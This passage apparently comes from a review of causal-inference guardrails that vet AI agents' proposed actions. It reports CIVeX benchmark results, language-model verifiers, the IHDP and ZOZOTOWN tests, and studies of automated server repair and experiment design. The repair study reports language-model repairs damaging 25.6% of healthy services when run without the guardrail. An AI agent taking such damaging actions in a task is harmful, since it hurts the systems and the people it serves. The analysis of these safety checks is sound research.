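| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word answers | 5.7% | 1.87 | 10.2% | 1.57 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |

Under strong confounding, CIVeX executed no harmful actions and reached 81% of the oracle's utility, but it left more than a quarter of the beneficial actions unexecuted. Under moderate confounding, it left about 40% of them unexecuted, while the policy gate got every decision right.

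### When the observational check fails

According to the appendix, the "policy gate" applies a fixed confidence test to the observational association between the action and the outcome. This makes it the closest thing in the benchmark to a guardrail that relies on conditional estimates. Despite its name and Rovai's description of it as "LLM-style", it uses neither a list of permitted actions nor a language model.

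The benchmark's equations explain why this gate goes from perfect to worse than useless. The average action changes utility by about 2.8 points. If the hidden factor follows a normal distribution, moderate confounding shifts the observed difference by at most about 0.3 points, too little to reverse that effect. Strong confounding shifts it by about 3.3 points, usually enough to reverse it.

Rovai also varied the strength of the confounder in the second set of cases. At strength 1.0, the policy gate matched the oracle with a utility of 2.75, while CIVeX scored 2.24. CIVeX first had higher utility than the gate at strength 2.0. The gate's harmful executions rose to 5.1% at that strength and 45.6% at strength 4.0, while CIVeX had none at any strength. Whether the causal check improved utility thus depended on the strength of the hidden confounder, which a designer cannot learn from the records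 alone.

The other observational verifier, which also required a lower confidence bound above zero, approved nothing at either level of confounding. Rovai says the bound was too unstable in this benchmark. The benchmark therefore doesn't usefully compare a causal estimate with an equally cautious conditional one.

### The experiments do most of the work

Under strong confounding, all of CIVeX's gain over abstaining came from the experiment option. Without that option, CIVeX abstained every time and scored 0.99. The graph correctly showed that the question could not be answered from the records, and CIVeX then used a randomised dataset to answer it.

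Rovai acknowledges that the experiment is idealised. The dataset was ready in advance, and the score ignores any harm done in collecting it. In practice, someone would have to carry out the suspect action repeatedly, about half the time in cases where it is harmful. Without any experiments, CIVeX still gained 0.61 over abstaining under moderate confounding, so checking the records has some value of its own.

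CIVeX also started with a correct graph. When Rovai relabelled half or more of the measured confounders as hidden, CIVeX still made no harmful executions, but its correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% of proposals. A later paper, *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026), found that CIVeX's safety depends on a correct graph, and that checking its approvals against a randomised sample restored safety.

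### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark cannot show whether a guardrail should treat the agent's proposal as evidence. In its equations, the hidden factor changes the outcome by the same amount whether or not the action goes ahead. The action's effect is therefore the same in every hidden situation within a case, and knowing why the agent proposed it would not change the estimate. CIVeX averages over all situations, so if uploads were beneficial on average, even a perfect experiment that ignored the proposals could lead it to approve the dangerous upload from the earlier example.

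The test also measures average utility, not the probability of a rare catastrophe. Typical losses are about as large as typical gains, and roughly half of the proposals are harmful. CIVeX had no harmful executions in 1,890 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.16% if the cases are independent. If the seven batches in which Rovai generated the cases are treated as the independent units instead, the upper limit is 43%, and this is the limit Rovai recommends for generalising. Neither limit is low enough to justify relying on CIVeX where a single harmful execution would be a disaster.

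### Language models as verifiers

The language models received the graph and a statistical summary, including the adjusted estimate with its confidence interval. For the step-by-step versions, the prompt also contained two worked examples and an instruction to execute an action only if the interval's lower bound was not negative.

With Claude Opus 4.7, this worked almost as well as CIVeX under moderate confounding. Under strong confounding, Opus executed no harmful actions but often abstained where CIVeX ran an experiment and then acted. Sonnet 4.6 acted more often and executed some harmful actions at both levels of confounding. The step-by-step results for strong confounding cover only five of the seven batches because Rovai's budget for model calls ran out.

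A fixed program applies the lower-bound rule every time, whereas a language model may misapply it. Rovai limits the conclusion to the models and prompts tested. A designer could avoid the problem by having the model help draw the graph and using a program for the final check.

### Two datasets from elsewhere

Rovai also tested CIVeX on data from the Infant Health and Development Program, an American trial. The test data combine real facts about the infants with simulated outcomes. Treating everyone would have been harmful in 6.5% of the 7,470 cases. CIVeX made 10 harmful decisions, or 0.13%, and its utility equalled the oracle's to two decimal places.

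This result supports the adjustment method but does not test hidden confounding, because CIVeX's graph treats all 25 background facts as observed confounders. CIVeX could also request experiments, which returned answers based on the true simulated effect. Without that option, it made the same share of harmful decisions but treated fewer of the cases that would have benefited.

The second dataset has real recommendations from the online fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN. In one set of records, an algorithm chose items partly based on past clicks, and in the other, items were chosen at random. Rovai counted an item as safe if its click rate under random choice was above average. A simple observational rule approved 16 of the 48 items with enough data, and half of those approvals were wrong, while CIVeX made no wrong approvals.

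However, the published figures imply that CIVeX approved nothing. CIVeX and the observational rule each made 27 correct decisions. For the observational rule, these were 8 approvals and 19 refusals. The figures also imply that 27 items were unsafe. CIVeX refused all 27, which accounts for all of its correct decisions, so it did no better than a rule that refuses every item.

### Other tests

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) studies a planner that simulates each candidate action three steps ahead and discards any whose predicted outcome is unsafe. A "do-wrapper" treats an action as an intervention by setting the chosen variables to their new values and letting a learned model predict the rest. The tests use synthetic systems of 10 or 20 variables.

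Madapathi measures unsafe choices on a scale where a planner that knows the true system scores 0 and one that assumes actions have no effect scores 1. In the smaller systems, the wrapper lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.38 for one type of model and from 0.45 to 0.36 for another. A model with a separate mechanism for each observed variable scored 0.25. When the same design had to learn its own variables, it scored 0.68, because setting one of those variables did not correspond to the intended action.

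The wrapper helped because the models no longer had to learn the direct effect of each action. These improvements did not come from removing hidden confounding, because the actions in the training data were random. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement after finding that the original test mainly measured how well models handled unfamiliar action values.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) directly compares confounded records with randomised experiments for a different kind of decision, choosing which of 20 language models should summarise a news article. Users who like short summaries may choose a model known for them and also rate its summaries more highly, so their preferences confound the ratings. Jin and Syrgkanis built the records and experiments by resampling scores for real summaries.

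With 2,000 confounded records, the average loss compared with the best choice was 0.0128 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was larger with only 20 randomised ratings (0.0170) and slightly smaller with 200 (0.0121). Across 48 settings, a method that combined both sources had the best average rank. A large biased dataset can be more useful than a very small unbiased one if the bias is mild. In the backup example, the bias is 0.236, more than twice the standard error of about 0.10 that an estimate from a trial of 20 deletions would have.

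Researchers rarely compare conditional and interventional estimates of harm on the same actions. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail for automatic server repair that tries each repair in a simplified replica of the system, which gives an interventional estimate. With the guardrail, repairs damaged 5.2% of previously healthy services, compared with 25.6% when a language model's repairs ran directly. Some of this improvement may come from human reviewers, who received 35% of the proposed actions.

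By contrast, the guardrail in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a conditional estimate, the chance of success based on similar past incidents. Failed or harmful repairs fell to 11.2%, from 18.3% under a fixed set of repair instructions, and the guardrail referred 36.5% of decisions to people. We cannot tell from the two studies' figures which kind of estimate is better, because the studies used different systems and definitions of harm, and neither tried the other kind of estimate on its own incidents.

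Confounded records can also worsen the agent's own performance. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adding confounded demonstrations made a standard learning algorithm worse at Atari games when the algorithm received only part of the information on the screen.

If a guardrail recommends an experiment, someone still has to design a valid one, and agents have done this poorly. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language-model agents design drones using a limited number of test flights. In some scenarios the agents saw only the drones that returned, many of which had damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna made drones less likely to survive, even though it looked sensible, because a working antenna helped enemies detect them. The best agent's drones survived 68.0% of the time, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs, and only 5–7%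 of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning.

In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents also failed to construct an estimate in 80% of the linear problems where the observational data were sufficient for one. An agent that proposes an action should therefore not be the only one to design or interpret the experiment used to decide whether the action is safe.
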